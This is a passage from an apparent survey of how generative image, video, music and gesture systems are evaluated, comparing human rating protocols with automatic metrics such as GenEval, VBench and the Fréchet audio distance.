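| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Raters agreed least in pairwise comparisons, perhaps because two images often match a prompt about equally well. Which generator did better also depended on the rating format. On the prompts from existing collections, Google's Muse did better than its Imagen when raters marked words, Imagen did better in pairwise comparisons, and the other two formats showed no significant difference. On the skill prompts, Muse did better in all four formats.

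A checklist can give misleading scores if its questions don't match the prompt. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", a program wrote questions asking whether there were cars. The four images scored only 0.50 to 0.67 on the checklist, although their overall scores were 0.87 to 1.

Raters asked whether an image fits its prompt may also mark it down for being badly drawn. To prevent this, in *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked raters two yes-or-no questions about each image, whether it matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, and analysed only the answers to the first.

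The paper's new set of 800 prompts, also called GenEval 2, replaces the first question with a checklist of three to ten items per prompt, such as an object, a colour, a count or a position. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the items right, but it got every item right on only 31.0% of the prompts. If each item had an independent 84.4% chance of being right, the generator would get every item right on 60% of three-item prompts and 18% of ten-item prompts. The actual figures were 58% and 4%. Ten-item prompts always include counts or relations, which are harder. The generator got 99% of objects right, but only about 70% of counts and positions.

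### CLIPScore: comparing embeddings

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's embedding t and the image's embedding v, multiplied by a constant, with negative values set to zero:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

A single embedding captures the general subject better than the details. "A giraffe to the left of a car" and "a car to the left of a giraffe" use the same words, so their embeddings tend to be close, and CLIPScore hardly penalises the wrong arrangement. It has similar trouble with counts and with colours attached to the wrong object. CLIP also cuts prompts off after 77 tokens, so errors in anything later don't affect the score.

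In the study by Wiles and colleagues, CLIP's scores for single images had a rank correlation of only 0.13 to 0.26 with people's ratings, depending on the format and the prompts.

### GenEval: detecting objects

*GenEval* (2023), by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, checks images generated from 553 prompts, which cover single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts, positions, and colours assigned to two different objects. An object detector finds the objects and draws a box around each. The program masks the background before CLIP chooses each object's colour, and uses simple geometry on the boxes to determine position. Each image passes or fails, and the score is the average pass rate over the six categories.

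GenEval can only test what its components recognise. Its detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and its prompts use COCO's objects, ten colours, counts from two to four and four positions. It has no test for materials, actions such as chasing, or whether one object is behind another.

It also marks some correct images as wrong. If an object has holes, the background shows through and can cause errors in the colour check. A suitcase under a table overlaps the table's bounding box, so the geometric rule is likely to reject the image.

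### Putting questions to a model

VQAScore is the probability that an AI model that can answer questions about pictures says "Yes" when given an image and the question "Does this image show…?" followed by the prompt. TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into several questions, and the score is the share that the question-answering model answers as expected. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, uses one question for each item in the prompt and averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the right answers.

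Suppose an image has the wooden giraffe and the red car, but the giraffe is on the right. The model might give the five items these probabilities: giraffe 0.99, wooden 0.98, car 0.99, red 0.98, position 0.10. TIFA would count four of the five as correct and score 0.8. The ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.81. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.62, because one low value lowers it more. Kamath and colleagues use the ordinary average to estimate how many items are correct, and the geometric mean to estimate how many prompts have every item correct.

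A rater would call this image wrong, so the geometric mean is too high. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% on whole prompts, while people gave it 31.0%. But it put 26 of the 28 pairs of generators in the same order as people. Soft-TIFA also scored a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

These metrics have blind spots too:

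- VQAScore doesn't show which part of the prompt failed.
- TIFA's language model may skip part of a long prompt or ask about something that isn't in it. When Wiles and colleagues made sure that the questions covered every key word, used probabilities and removed unrelated questions, the correlation with people's overall scores rose from 0.32 to 0.51 on prompts from existing collections.
- Any question-based metric depends on what the image model can see. On verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave four recent generators 31.4% on average, while people gave them 65.0%.

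Automatic metrics disagree with human ratings partly because the raters disagree with one another. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), five people and an AI judge answered the same yes-or-no questions about generated images, and the judge disagreed with the people's majority answer more often on topics where the people also disagreed with one another.

### How GenEval lost touch with people

When GenEval appeared, it agreed with people on 83% of images. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues checked it on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, collecting 23,226 new ratings with three raters per image. The last column, which is not from their study, shows the score GenEval would give if it still misjudged 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones.

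| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | GenEval if 17% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | +2.4 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | −3.1 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | −5.4 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | −7.4 | 68 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | −10.1 | 65 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | −8.9 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | −11.0 | 78 |
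| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | −17.7 | 78 |

People rated Gemini first, but GenEval placed it third. The 17.7-point gap is far larger than the 2- or 3-point gains that papers usually report on GenEval.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images, because the detector was trained on ordinary photographs and does worse on newer, less conventional pictures. In one case it labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird, probably because the toothbrush was in the sky.

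The last column suggests that much of the gap would have opened even if the detector had stayed as accurate as before. Wrongly failed and wrongly passed images roughly cancel out when about half of a generator's images are right, but almost every scoring mistake lowers the score when nearly all are right. Whatever the cause of the gap, GenEval can't rank good generators reliably.

VQAScore provides better evidence of real drift. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three versions of the Qwen image model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version separated correct from incorrect images well for generators older than itself, but did so less and less well for newer ones. How well a version separates them does not depend on how many images are correct. Soft-TIFA declined less, possibly because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar images, but Kamath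 and colleagues warn that it may drift too.

GenEval is also saturated. Most recent generators first have a language model expand the prompt. With expanded prompts, human raters passed 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from the four best generators, Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. With 553 images per generator, the margin of error is about two points, so even the human ratings could not separate the four.

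Researchers still report GenEval scores, now often with a warning. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) notes that detector errors can penalise images that satisfy the prompt. In *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving fit to the prompt, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 correct. The check did not cover images that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how many of those were wrong.

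### VBench: sixteen dimensions of video quality

A video can match its prompt in every frame and still flicker, or show a dog that changes breed halfway through. VBench, a widely used test from 2024, therefore scores videos on 16 dimensions, each with its own program. These are some of them:

| Dimension | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Whether the subject keeps its appearance | Compares embeddings of the frames |
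| Dynamic degree | How much movement there is | Tracks movement between frames |
| Aesthetic quality | How attractive the frames are | Predictor trained on human ratings |
| Object class | Whether the requested object appears | Object detector |
| Human action | Whether the requested action occurs | Action classifier |

The separate scores show where a system is weak, but a full run needs 6,230 videos.

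*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, May 2026) compared VBench with human judgments. Six video models each made one video for each of 50 prompts. Seven people then compared the videos in pairs, without knowing which model had made them, and cast 2,696 votes. In the paper's own benchmark, WorldJen, the AI judge Gemini 3 Flash answers ten prompt-specific questions on each of up to 16 dimensions, giving each answer as a score from 1 to 5. The table gives Bradley–Terry ratings from the human votes and from two runs of the judge.

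| Model | People | AI judge, run 1 | AI judge, run 2 | VBench rank | Motion smoothness (VBench) | Dynamic degree (VBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 1652 | 1640 | 1 | 0.983 | 0.880 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1572 | 1628 | 1596 | 4 | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 1518 | 1509 | 1520 | 3 | 0.971 | 0.960 |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 1504 | 1439 | 5 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 1462 | 1433 | 1468 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.980 |
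| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 1274 | 1337 | 6 | 0.969 | 0.960 |

In its first run, the judge put all 15 pairs of models in the same order as people did. VBench matched 11.

Inbasekar and colleagues blame saturation, writing that three VBench dimensions lie near 0.97–0.99 for all modern models. In their own results, only motion smoothness was in that range, while subject consistency was 0.85 to 0.88 and background consistency 0.91 to 0.93. The models still scored close together on all three, differing by at most 0.031.

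Two other causes probably contributed. The two models that people liked best had the lowest dynamic degree, VBench's measure of movement, which lowered their scores. VBench also can't compute all its dimensions on videos made from prompts outside its own set. None of the seven scores that Inbasekar and colleagues could use, one of them from the newer VBench 2.0, compares the video with its prompt, so their comparison doesn't test how well VBench measures fit to the prompt.

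### What six models can show

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as people did. A random order would do this once in 720 tries, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck. However, people's ratings fall into three groups, with two models at the top, three in the middle and one at the bottom. A judge that can only tell the groups apart gets 11 of the 15 pairs right and has a one in 12 chance of guessing the order within the groups. In the second run, the same judge put Hunyuan above LTX-2 and matched people on 14 pairs.

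Another judge, the open model Gemma 4, matched only 12 pairs, one more than VBench. But all three of its mistakes were within groups, while VBench placed two middle models above Kling. Comparing six models can therefore show that a metric separates strong systems from weak ones, but not that it can rank systems of similar quality.

The human votes also have limits. On average, two raters agreed on 66.9% of pairs, and one of the seven raters was a co-author who cast 28% of the votes. Inbasekar and colleagues used the AI judge's scores to predict single votes on new prompts and were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

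Two larger benchmarks cover videos made of several shots. *MSVBench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 20 systems and reports a rank correlation of 0.944 with human judgements. *MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 19 and reports 0.915. For subjective qualities, the AI judge in *MSAVBench* answers fixed multiple-choice questions instead of giving a score directly. Both benchmarks tested systems ranging from leading commercial products to much weaker ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

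### Videos drawn by code

Researchers checked VBench against human judgments of videos from models that generate pixels directly. AI coding models can also make videos, by writing a program that draws and animates a scene, often with simple shapes. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) tested VBench on such videos. For each of 120 VBench prompts, it used one video each from two coding models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and one from MiniMax-H3, which generates pixels. Three people judged whether each video did what the prompt asked.

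For the prompt "baby waking up", a code-drawn video showed a baby waking and stretching, but its VBench action score was 0. MiniMax-H3's video scored 1, although the baby stayed asleep. VBench's classifier checks whether a scene resembles the footage of that action it was trained on, and a cartoon baby may not resemble that footage.

VBench agreed with people on 71.6% of the videos, while the AI judges GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with them on 92.7% and 93.9%. VBench's figure doesn't show how often it agrees with people in general, because Zhu and colleagues chose half of the prompts so that VBench would accept one video and reject the other. The judges' figures are high partly because most of the videos did what was asked, so accepting every video would have given 88.6% agreement. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 20 of the 41 videos that people had failed.

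VBench's results also depended on drawing style. Human raters passed about 96% of the videos from each coding model, but VBench passed 87.5% of Astra's and only 59.2% of those from Opus 5.5, which more often used minimal shapes.

Zhu and colleagues tested what the metrics respond to by editing the programs behind successful videos so that the requested event no longer happened. When they froze the actor, VBench's action score stayed the same in nine of ten pairs of original and edited videos. When they redirected a moving object so that it missed its target, the score never changed. Swapping left and right had no effect on the spatial score, because VBench's rule uses the distance between objects but not the direction. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the edited video a lower score in all 50 pairs, although in some of them it still accepted the edited video or rejected the original.

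The judge normally saw eight frames from each video. When it saw only the middle frame, its agreement with people fell only slightly, from 92.7% to 91.1%. But among the ten pairs where the edit reversed the order of events, the number in which it judged both videos correctly fell from ten to zero.

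## Music: listener preferences and audio distances

Music prompts give raters less to check than image prompts do. Raters can see whether a picture contains a wooden giraffe and a red car, but whether a recording fits "a calm piano piece for a rainy evening" is mostly a matter of taste. Researchers therefore usually ask how good the music is and, separately, how well it fits the prompt. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) also lists musical structure and vocal quality among the aspects that studies rate, and notes that most studies define their own criteria.

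### Experts and visitors

For *MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two conservatory teachers and 12 advanced students rated 2,748 clips from 31 models. Five of them gave each clip two scores from 1 to 5, one for overall musical impression and one for its match to the prompt. The prompts covered only pop and classical music, the genres that professional raters tend to know best. The researchers played some clips twice to catch inconsistent raters. They also hid real recordings among the clips and discarded the scores of anyone who gave one of them less than 3. This removes careless raters, but it also removes anyone who dislikes one of the recordings.

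*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) applies Chatbot Arena's method and voting options to pairs of generated tracks. The site accepts a vote only after the visitor has played at least four seconds of each track, and it records when they press play and pause. It also hides the tracks' lengths and delivers both tracks at once, so that a fast model gains no advantage. Another voting site, run by Artificial Analysis, plays all tracks at about the same loudness, according to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026).

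Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, favour pairwise votes because a MUSHRA test of generated music, like one of synthetic speech, would lack a suitable reference.

### Twelve systems and 15,600 votes

In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) compared 12 systems with one another and with human recordings. Each prompt was a set of three tags, such as a genre, an instrument and a mood, taken from a collection of 55,000 tracks. For 100 of these prompts, listeners compared every possible pair among the 12 generated clips and the human recording, or 78 pairs per prompt and 7,800 in all.

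Each pair received one vote on "What music clip do you prefer?" and one on "Which music clip is better described by", followed by the tags. Ties were not allowed. More than 2,500 people took part through Prolific, all aged 18 to 34, fluent in English and users of music streaming services. Each answered three questions of each kind and a check question comparing a real track with white noise.

Listeners rated three commercial systems above the human recordings, with Suno v3.5 first, followed by Suno v3 and Udio. Every clip was instrumental and lasted ten seconds, too short to reveal whether a piece develops, so the ratings don't show that these systems compose better than people. The choice of excerpt may also have favored them over systems that produce only short clips. For tracks longer than ten seconds, including those by Suno, Udio and the human musicians, the researchers used the passage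 with the most energy, but they had no such choice with the short clips.

### One formula, many encoders

The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) uses the same formula as FID, but its encoder processes audio instead of images. Kilgour and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to evaluate programs that clean up music recordings. The original encoder, VGGish, was trained to classify sounds. Researchers now use many others, and scores from different encoders are not comparable.

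Grötschla and colleagues calculated FAD with five encoders. Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) point out in *MuQ-Eval* that every metric in that study misranked at least one system. The table gives one such example for each version of FAD, with Kendall's tau calculated from the published scores of the 12 systems.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Tau with listeners | A misranked system |
|---|---|---|---|
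| CLAP (music version) | Match music and other sounds with text | 0.71 | Stable Audio 2: 4th for listeners, 7th by FAD |
| CLAP (general version) | Match sounds with text | 0.56 | Riffusion: 7th, 12th |
| PANN | Classify sounds | 0.44 | AudioLDM 2 Large: 12th, 4th |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.29 | Suno v3.5: 1st, 7th |
| EnCodec | Compress sound | 0.29 | Suno v3.5: 1st, 7th |

Some ranking mistakes matter little, because listeners rated several systems in the middle almost equally. But when the audio distance is computed with VGGish, the listeners' favourite system ranks behind AudioLDM 2 Music, which they had placed eleventh.

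Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, found even weaker agreement. Crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips from seven open systems and chose the better clip for sound quality and for musicality, with ties allowed. They did not see the prompts, because FAD does not use them either. FAD with VGGish had a tau of 0.14 with the listeners' ranking. It ranked all three versions of MusicGen, the listeners' top three, below three other systems.

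Huang and colleagues proposed a different metric, the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which reached 0.62. Its encoder, MERT, was trained on music recordings without human labels. MAD sorts the embeddings of real and generated clips into clusters and compares the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. It can therefore detect missing kinds of music that the Fréchet distance may not.

The evidence for MAD is promising but limited. Seven systems make only 21 pairs, and the p-value was 0.07, so MAD's agreement with listeners could be due to chance. All four pairs that MAD misordered included Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and listeners ranked fifth.

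The two studies also got different results with CLAP. FAD with a CLAP encoder had a tau of 0.14 in Huang and colleagues' study, and 0.56 and 0.71 in the larger one. Huang and colleagues did not include Suno and Udio, which are easy to tell from the rest, but leaving them out of the larger study lowers 0.71 only to 0.58. The studies also used different prompts and different real music for comparison, and earlier research had shown that the choice of real music can change FAD considerably.

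### What an encoder learns to ignore

An encoder keeps the information it needs for its training task and tends to discard the rest. If it gives a damaged recording the same embedding as the clean one, FAD can't detect the damage, however obvious it is to a listener. Jeong (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* by altering recordings in controlled ways and measuring how far FAD rose. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1. A higher score means a stronger reaction to damage or disorder, except in the last column, where it means more tolerance of small changes in pitch and speed that listeners usually accept.

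| Encoder | What it learned to do | Noise, muffling, echo | Sounds reversed or shuffled | Tolerance of small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Fill in hidden parts of a recording | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| EnCodec | Compress sound | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Whisper has to transcribe the same words from noisy and clean recordings, so it learns to disregard noise but not the order of sounds, which changes the words. EnCodec does nearly the opposite, responding to noise but little to order. VGGish reacts strongly even to a shift of one semitone, so training a generator to lower FAD computed with VGGish might discourage ordinary variation.

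Jeong used speech and everyday noises and did not ask listeners. Huang and colleagues tested music. They made 11 collections of clips with increasing damage and checked whether a metric put them in the right order. When the damage was added noise, every encoder gave a perfect order. They then changed the pitch and timing of random notes, which leaves the sound clean but the music wrong. The rank correlation tau, averaged over MAUVE and recall, was then 0.98 with the medium-sized MusicGen as the encoder, 0.75 with MERT, 0.53 with VGGish and 0.51 with CLAP.

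The training tasks probably explain this. A network can learn to tell a guitar from a siren without registering which notes the guitar plays, but MusicGen learned to predict how music continues, which requires tracking the notes. Huang and colleagues nevertheless chose MERT for MAD, to avoid judging music generators with another music generator.

On the wrong-note test, tau also depended on the distance used. It averaged 0.73 across the encoders for MAUVE and 0.44 for the Fréchet distance, but it varied widely between encoders for both.

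For faults in the sound itself, the choice of encoder seems to matter more than the choice of distance. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) compared FAD with ratings of compressed speech and music by 66 listeners. The rank correlation ranged from 0.52 with one version of CLAP to 0.88 with a version trained on music. Replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance changed the correlation by at most 0.11, and usually lowered it. These results may not carry over to generated music, because compressed audio has an original to compare with and compression does not introduce wrong notes.

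### Scoring one clip

FAD and MAD compare collections of tracks, so they can't be used to judge which of two tracks is better or to pick the best of ten attempts. For that, researchers train predictors on human ratings, as they do for speech.

MuQ-Eval is an open predictor of this kind. It passes a ten-second clip through MuQ, an encoder that learned from music without human ratings. Zhu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top of it to predict the experts' scores from MusicEval. Its predictions for musical impression had a rank correlation with the experts' scores of 0.957 across the 31 models and 0.838 across single clips. A version that also adapted the encoder reached 0.761 on single clips after training on only 150 clips. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a listener could train a personal version by rating that many songs, but one person's ratings would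 be noisier than the five-expert averages used in the test.

The test clips came from the same 31 models as the training clips. Because quality in MusicEval is fairly consistent within each model and differs between models, part of the network's score could come from recognising which model made a clip. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the network on other collections.

They also damaged 114 of the best clips to see whether the predicted score fell. It fell for 99% of clips with heavy noise and 97% with heavy MP3 compression, but only for 51% with the largest change in pitch and 58% with the largest change in speed, where guessing would give 50%. They count the pitch and speed results as a weakness, but moving a whole piece up or down in pitch keeps the melody intact, so a score that stays the same may be partly right. Random wrong notes, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, would be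 more informative.

Predictors that do well on one collection of human ratings can fail on another. Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics scores a clip on production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, compared these scores with ratings from five collections. The enjoyment score correlated at 0.62 with the experts' ratings in MusicEval, at 0.24 with votes from Music Arena and at 0.04 with the preferences collected by Huang and colleagues.

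On that last collection, *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) checked how often listeners had chosen the clip that Audiobox Aesthetics scored higher. For musicality, they had chosen the clip with the higher usefulness score 62.3% of the time and the clip with the higher complexity score 48.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Audiobox Aesthetics also gave several generators higher enjoyment scores than human recordings, even after Zhang and colleagues removed recordings labelled as low quality.

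Li and colleagues built a predictor from signals inside MusicGen, such as how far each sound in a clip departs from the model's prediction. A simple average of these departures predicted quality poorly, but a network trained on how they change over time and on the model's internal concepts reached correlations of about 0.8 on most collections. On the preferences from Huang and colleagues it reached as much as 0.99, but this figure is misleading because a network that only recognised which system made each clip would do almost as well. Each clip in that collection appeared in a single comparison, so Li and colleagues gave it the rating of its system, plus a small adjustment for the vote.

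Fit to the prompt is harder to predict than musical quality. MuQ-Eval doesn't take the prompt as input, and its correlation with the experts' fit ratings is only 0.59. Fit is also harder to predict for metrics that do use the prompt. One of the best entries in the contest described in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a rank correlation across models of 0.965 for quality and 0.902 for fit.

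### What the questions measure

Trained predictors also depend on the questions that raters answered. Psychometricians, who study how to measure opinions and abilities, normally test a questionnaire by giving it to many people and checking which answers rise and fall together. If people who rate the melody highly always rate the rhythm highly too, the two questions may measure the same thing.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (November 2026), Silveira, Morais and colleagues applied a variant of this method that needs no listeners. They started from 150 papers on music generation published between 2020 and 2025 at ISMIR, a leading music technology conference. Only five papers had working links to their questionnaires, so the researchers took the questions from the papers' descriptions, had a language model rewrite them in a standard form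 and corrected the results by hand, which gave them 284 questions.

The researchers turned the wording of each question into an embedding and linked questions with similar meanings. After a program removed near-duplicates, the remaining 57 questions formed six groups. When the researchers repeated the grouping on resampled data, each question landed in the same group 84% to 100% of the time. A music professor among the authors named the groups.

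| Group | Most typical question |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | Does the drummer keep a steady tempo? |
| Melody | What is the overall quality of the melody? |
| Audio | How good is the sound quality? |
| Composition | Do you like this composition? |
| Structure | How good is the long-term structure? |
| Lyrics | Do the lyrics give a similar impression to the input text? |

The wording in the table is shortened. Silveira and colleagues propose the six groups as the basis for a common questionnaire. Harmony did not form a separate group because the questions about it either duplicated others or fell into groups such as melody.

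The groups show which questions mean similar things, but not whether listeners can judge them separately. Silveira and colleagues cite evidence that people often answer similarly worded questions in similar ways, but a listener who enjoys a song may still give it high marks for everything. In the study by Huang and colleagues, votes on sound quality and musicality were the same for 61% of pairs, so listeners distinguished the two at least some of the time.

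The typical questions would also need revising before use. The rhythm question suits only music with drums, and the composition question asks about personal taste, as the researchers acknowledge. None of the six groups covers how well the music itself fits a text prompt. Silveira and colleagues recommend trying the groups in new listening tests and repeating the analysis with papers from other conferences.

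## Gestures for speech: rating realism and fit separately

People move their hands when they talk, so an animated character that speaks with its arms at its sides looks odd. Animators can add gestures by hand, but Nagy and colleagues point out that this is slow and difficult, even for someone who only chooses and times ready-made clips. Gesture-generation systems automatically calculate the character's pose many times a second from a recording of speech, its transcript or both, and a rendering program turns the poses into a video. Most recent systems learn from motion capture, which records the joint movements of real people as they talk.

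Some gestures follow the rhythm of speech, such as a small downward beat of the hand on a stressed word. Others carry meaning, such as spreading the arms on the word "huge". Researchers usually ask raters how natural the motion looks, which they call realism or human-likeness, and, in a separate question, how well it fits the speech. Raters can check an image against a list of items, but they can't do this with a gesture, so they judge fit as a whole and find it hard to ignore how good the motion looks.

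### Real gestures with the wrong speech

The GENEA Challenge (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) tested gesture systems side by side in 2020, 2022 and 2023. All teams trained on the same recordings and submitted motion for new speech, which the organisers rendered with the same character. The organisers also chose the clips for the user studies, so teams could not submit only their best results.

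The first challenge used recordings of one actor. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies with 125 raters each. Raters in both studies saw up to eight videos on a page, all for the same stretch of speech, and scored each from 0 to 100. In the realism study the videos were silent, and the question was "How human-like does the gesture motion appear?" In the fit study the videos had sound, and the question was "How appropriate are the gestures for the speech?" The organisers told the raters in the fit study to disregard the quality of the motion.

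As a control in the fit study, the organisers also played the actor's recorded gestures with speech from a different clip. The table gives median scores for the recordings and for four of the seven systems.

| Source of the motion | Realism | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, with its own speech | 72 | 81 |
| Recorded, with the wrong speech | (same clips) | 56 |
| System SC | 57 | 50 |
| System SD | 60 | 49 |
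| System SE | 49 | 47 |
| System BT | 55 | 38 |

Real gestures paired with the wrong speech came second on fit, ahead of every system. A program that ignored the speech and played back random recordings of real gestures could therefore have won this part of the challenge.

The score of 56 is partly justified, because the actor talked in a similar way throughout and a beat of the hand suits many sentences. The raters also separated the two questions to some extent, since they found BT's motion more realistic than SE's but a worse fit. But *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, a later analysis of the same ratings, found a correlation of 0.51 between how realistic a clip looked and how well raters thought it fitted the speech, so telling them to disregard quality had not fully separated the two judgements.

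### Rating realism: the 2022 protocol

For the second challenge, the organisers kept most of the realism study and replaced the fit study. The realism study worked as follows:

1. The organisers cut short clips from each system's motion and from the recordings, and rendered them all without sound, so that the speech could not influence the ratings.
2. Each page showed eight videos for the same stretch of speech. One was always the recorded human motion, which the page did not identify.
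3. The rater set a slider from 0 to 100 under each video to show how human-like the motion appeared. Labels divided the scale into five equal bands, from "bad" to "excellent".
4. Each rater completed ten pages. The order of clips and systems varied, so that no system benefited from its place on the page.
5. A few of the videos were attention checks.
6. The organisers compared systems in pairs, using only pages that showed both.

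An attention check looks like an ordinary video until a caption tells the rater to set the slider to a particular number. In studies with sound, a synthetic voice may give the instruction instead. The 2020 organisers accepted answers within three points of the number. They avoided the numbers 13 to 19 and the tens from 30 to 90, because pairs like "thirteen" and "thirty" sound alike. That year, 23 raters were removed from the realism study and 40 from the fit study for failing at least one check, leaving 125 in each. Raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned £5.75 for the 2020 realism study, which took about 33 minutes, and £6 for each study in 2023.

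The paired comparison uses only the difference between two scores from the same rater on the same page, so it needs no z-scores. The organisers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks in each direction. For example, system A's score minus system B's might be +12, +8, −3, +20 and +5 on five pages. Ordered by size, the differences are 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20, so the ranks in A's favour add up to 14 and those in B's favour to 1. If the systems were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur one time in eight, so five pages are too few to show a difference. In the 2020 studies, every comparison used at least 796 pages.

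Testing many pairs of systems would produce some significant differences by chance, so the organisers also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 28 pairs and a threshold of 0.01, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01/28, the next below 0.01/27, and so on until one fails.

Paired tests leave many ratings unused when there are many systems. In 2023 the realism study had 15 sources of motion but only eight places on a page, so any two systems appeared together on only about a quarter of pages. The organisers switched to an unpaired test, which uses all the ratings but no longer cancels out differences between raters.

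### Motion rated above the recordings

The 2022 challenge had separate contests for full-body and upper-body motion. In each, raters gave one system a higher median realism score than the recorded human motion, 71 to 70 for the full body and 69 to 63 for the upper body. The upper-body gap is large enough to take seriously, though the full-body gap makes little practical difference.

The likely explanation is that the recordings had faults. Motion capture can lose track of a finger or make a body tremble, and raters who see only the animation cannot tell that a real person made the movement. A system that has learned from many hours of recordings can produce a smooth gesture where a particular recording has a glitch. The results of the 2023 challenge are consistent with this explanation. Its organisers used similar recordings but left out clips with serious faults, such as whole-body vibration,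 and this time no system's median was higher than that of the recordings, although two came close. The systems were also different, so the comparison does not prove that faults in the recordings caused the earlier result.

Even good recordings score well below 100, because the character has no mouth or gaze and raters rarely give top marks. A system that matches recorded motion has therefore matched it as this character displays it, including any faults in the recording.

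### The matched–mismatched test

To measure fit, the 2022 organisers stopped comparing systems with one another. Raters saw two videos with the same speech and with motion from the same source. One video showed the motion that belonged to that speech, and the other showed motion that belonged to a different clip. Raters chose the video whose motion matched the speech better, or said the two were equal.

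The score is the share of votes for the matched video, with ties counted as half a vote. If 50 of 100 raters choose the matched video, 30 choose the other and 20 call them equal, the score is 60%. A system that ignores the speech should score about 50% however good its motion looks, because neither video is connected to the words. Real gestures played at random, which came second in 2020, would also get 50%.

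| Source of the motion | Share preferring the matched video |
|---|---|
| Recorded, full body | 74.0% |
| Recorded, upper body | 75.4% |
| Best system | 60.5% |
| Chance | 50% |

Raters failed to prefer the matching video about a quarter of the time even when a real person had made the gestures. The clips are short, and some real gestures would suit either sentence, so 100% is not a realistic target. The best system scored 10.5 points above chance, compared with about 25 for the recordings of real people. The systems that rivalled real people on silent video had mostly failed to learn which gestures go with which words.

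In *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2023), raters could say whether a video was slightly or clearly better. The organisers scored the five possible answers from −2 to 2, where 0 is chance. The recordings averaged 0.81. The best of 14 systems averaged 0.39, or 62% when counted as simple votes, and two systems were indistinguishable from chance.

That challenge also tested whether a character reacts suitably to the other person in a conversation, for example by nodding. For moments when the other person was talking, each system generated the character's motion twice. The character's own speech was the same both times, but the second time the system received the words and movements of a different partner. Raters saw both versions beside the real partner and chose the one "better suited for the interaction". The best system averaged only 0.09. One of the systems that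 best matched its own speech scored slightly below chance on this test, so matching one's own speech and responding to a partner seem to be separate skills. Recorded human motion averaged 0.63, but that isn't a fair target for the systems. The organisers had no recordings of the same person saying the same thing to someone else, so the mismatched version also differed in the character's own speech.

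### Holding the motion still

Realism could still influence the votes in the 2022 test, because the two videos showed different movements from the same system. If one had a smooth gesture and the other a jerk, raters could choose the smooth one regardless of the speech. That year, a clip's realism and raters' preference for it correlated at 0.26 and 0.32, which is weaker than in 2020.

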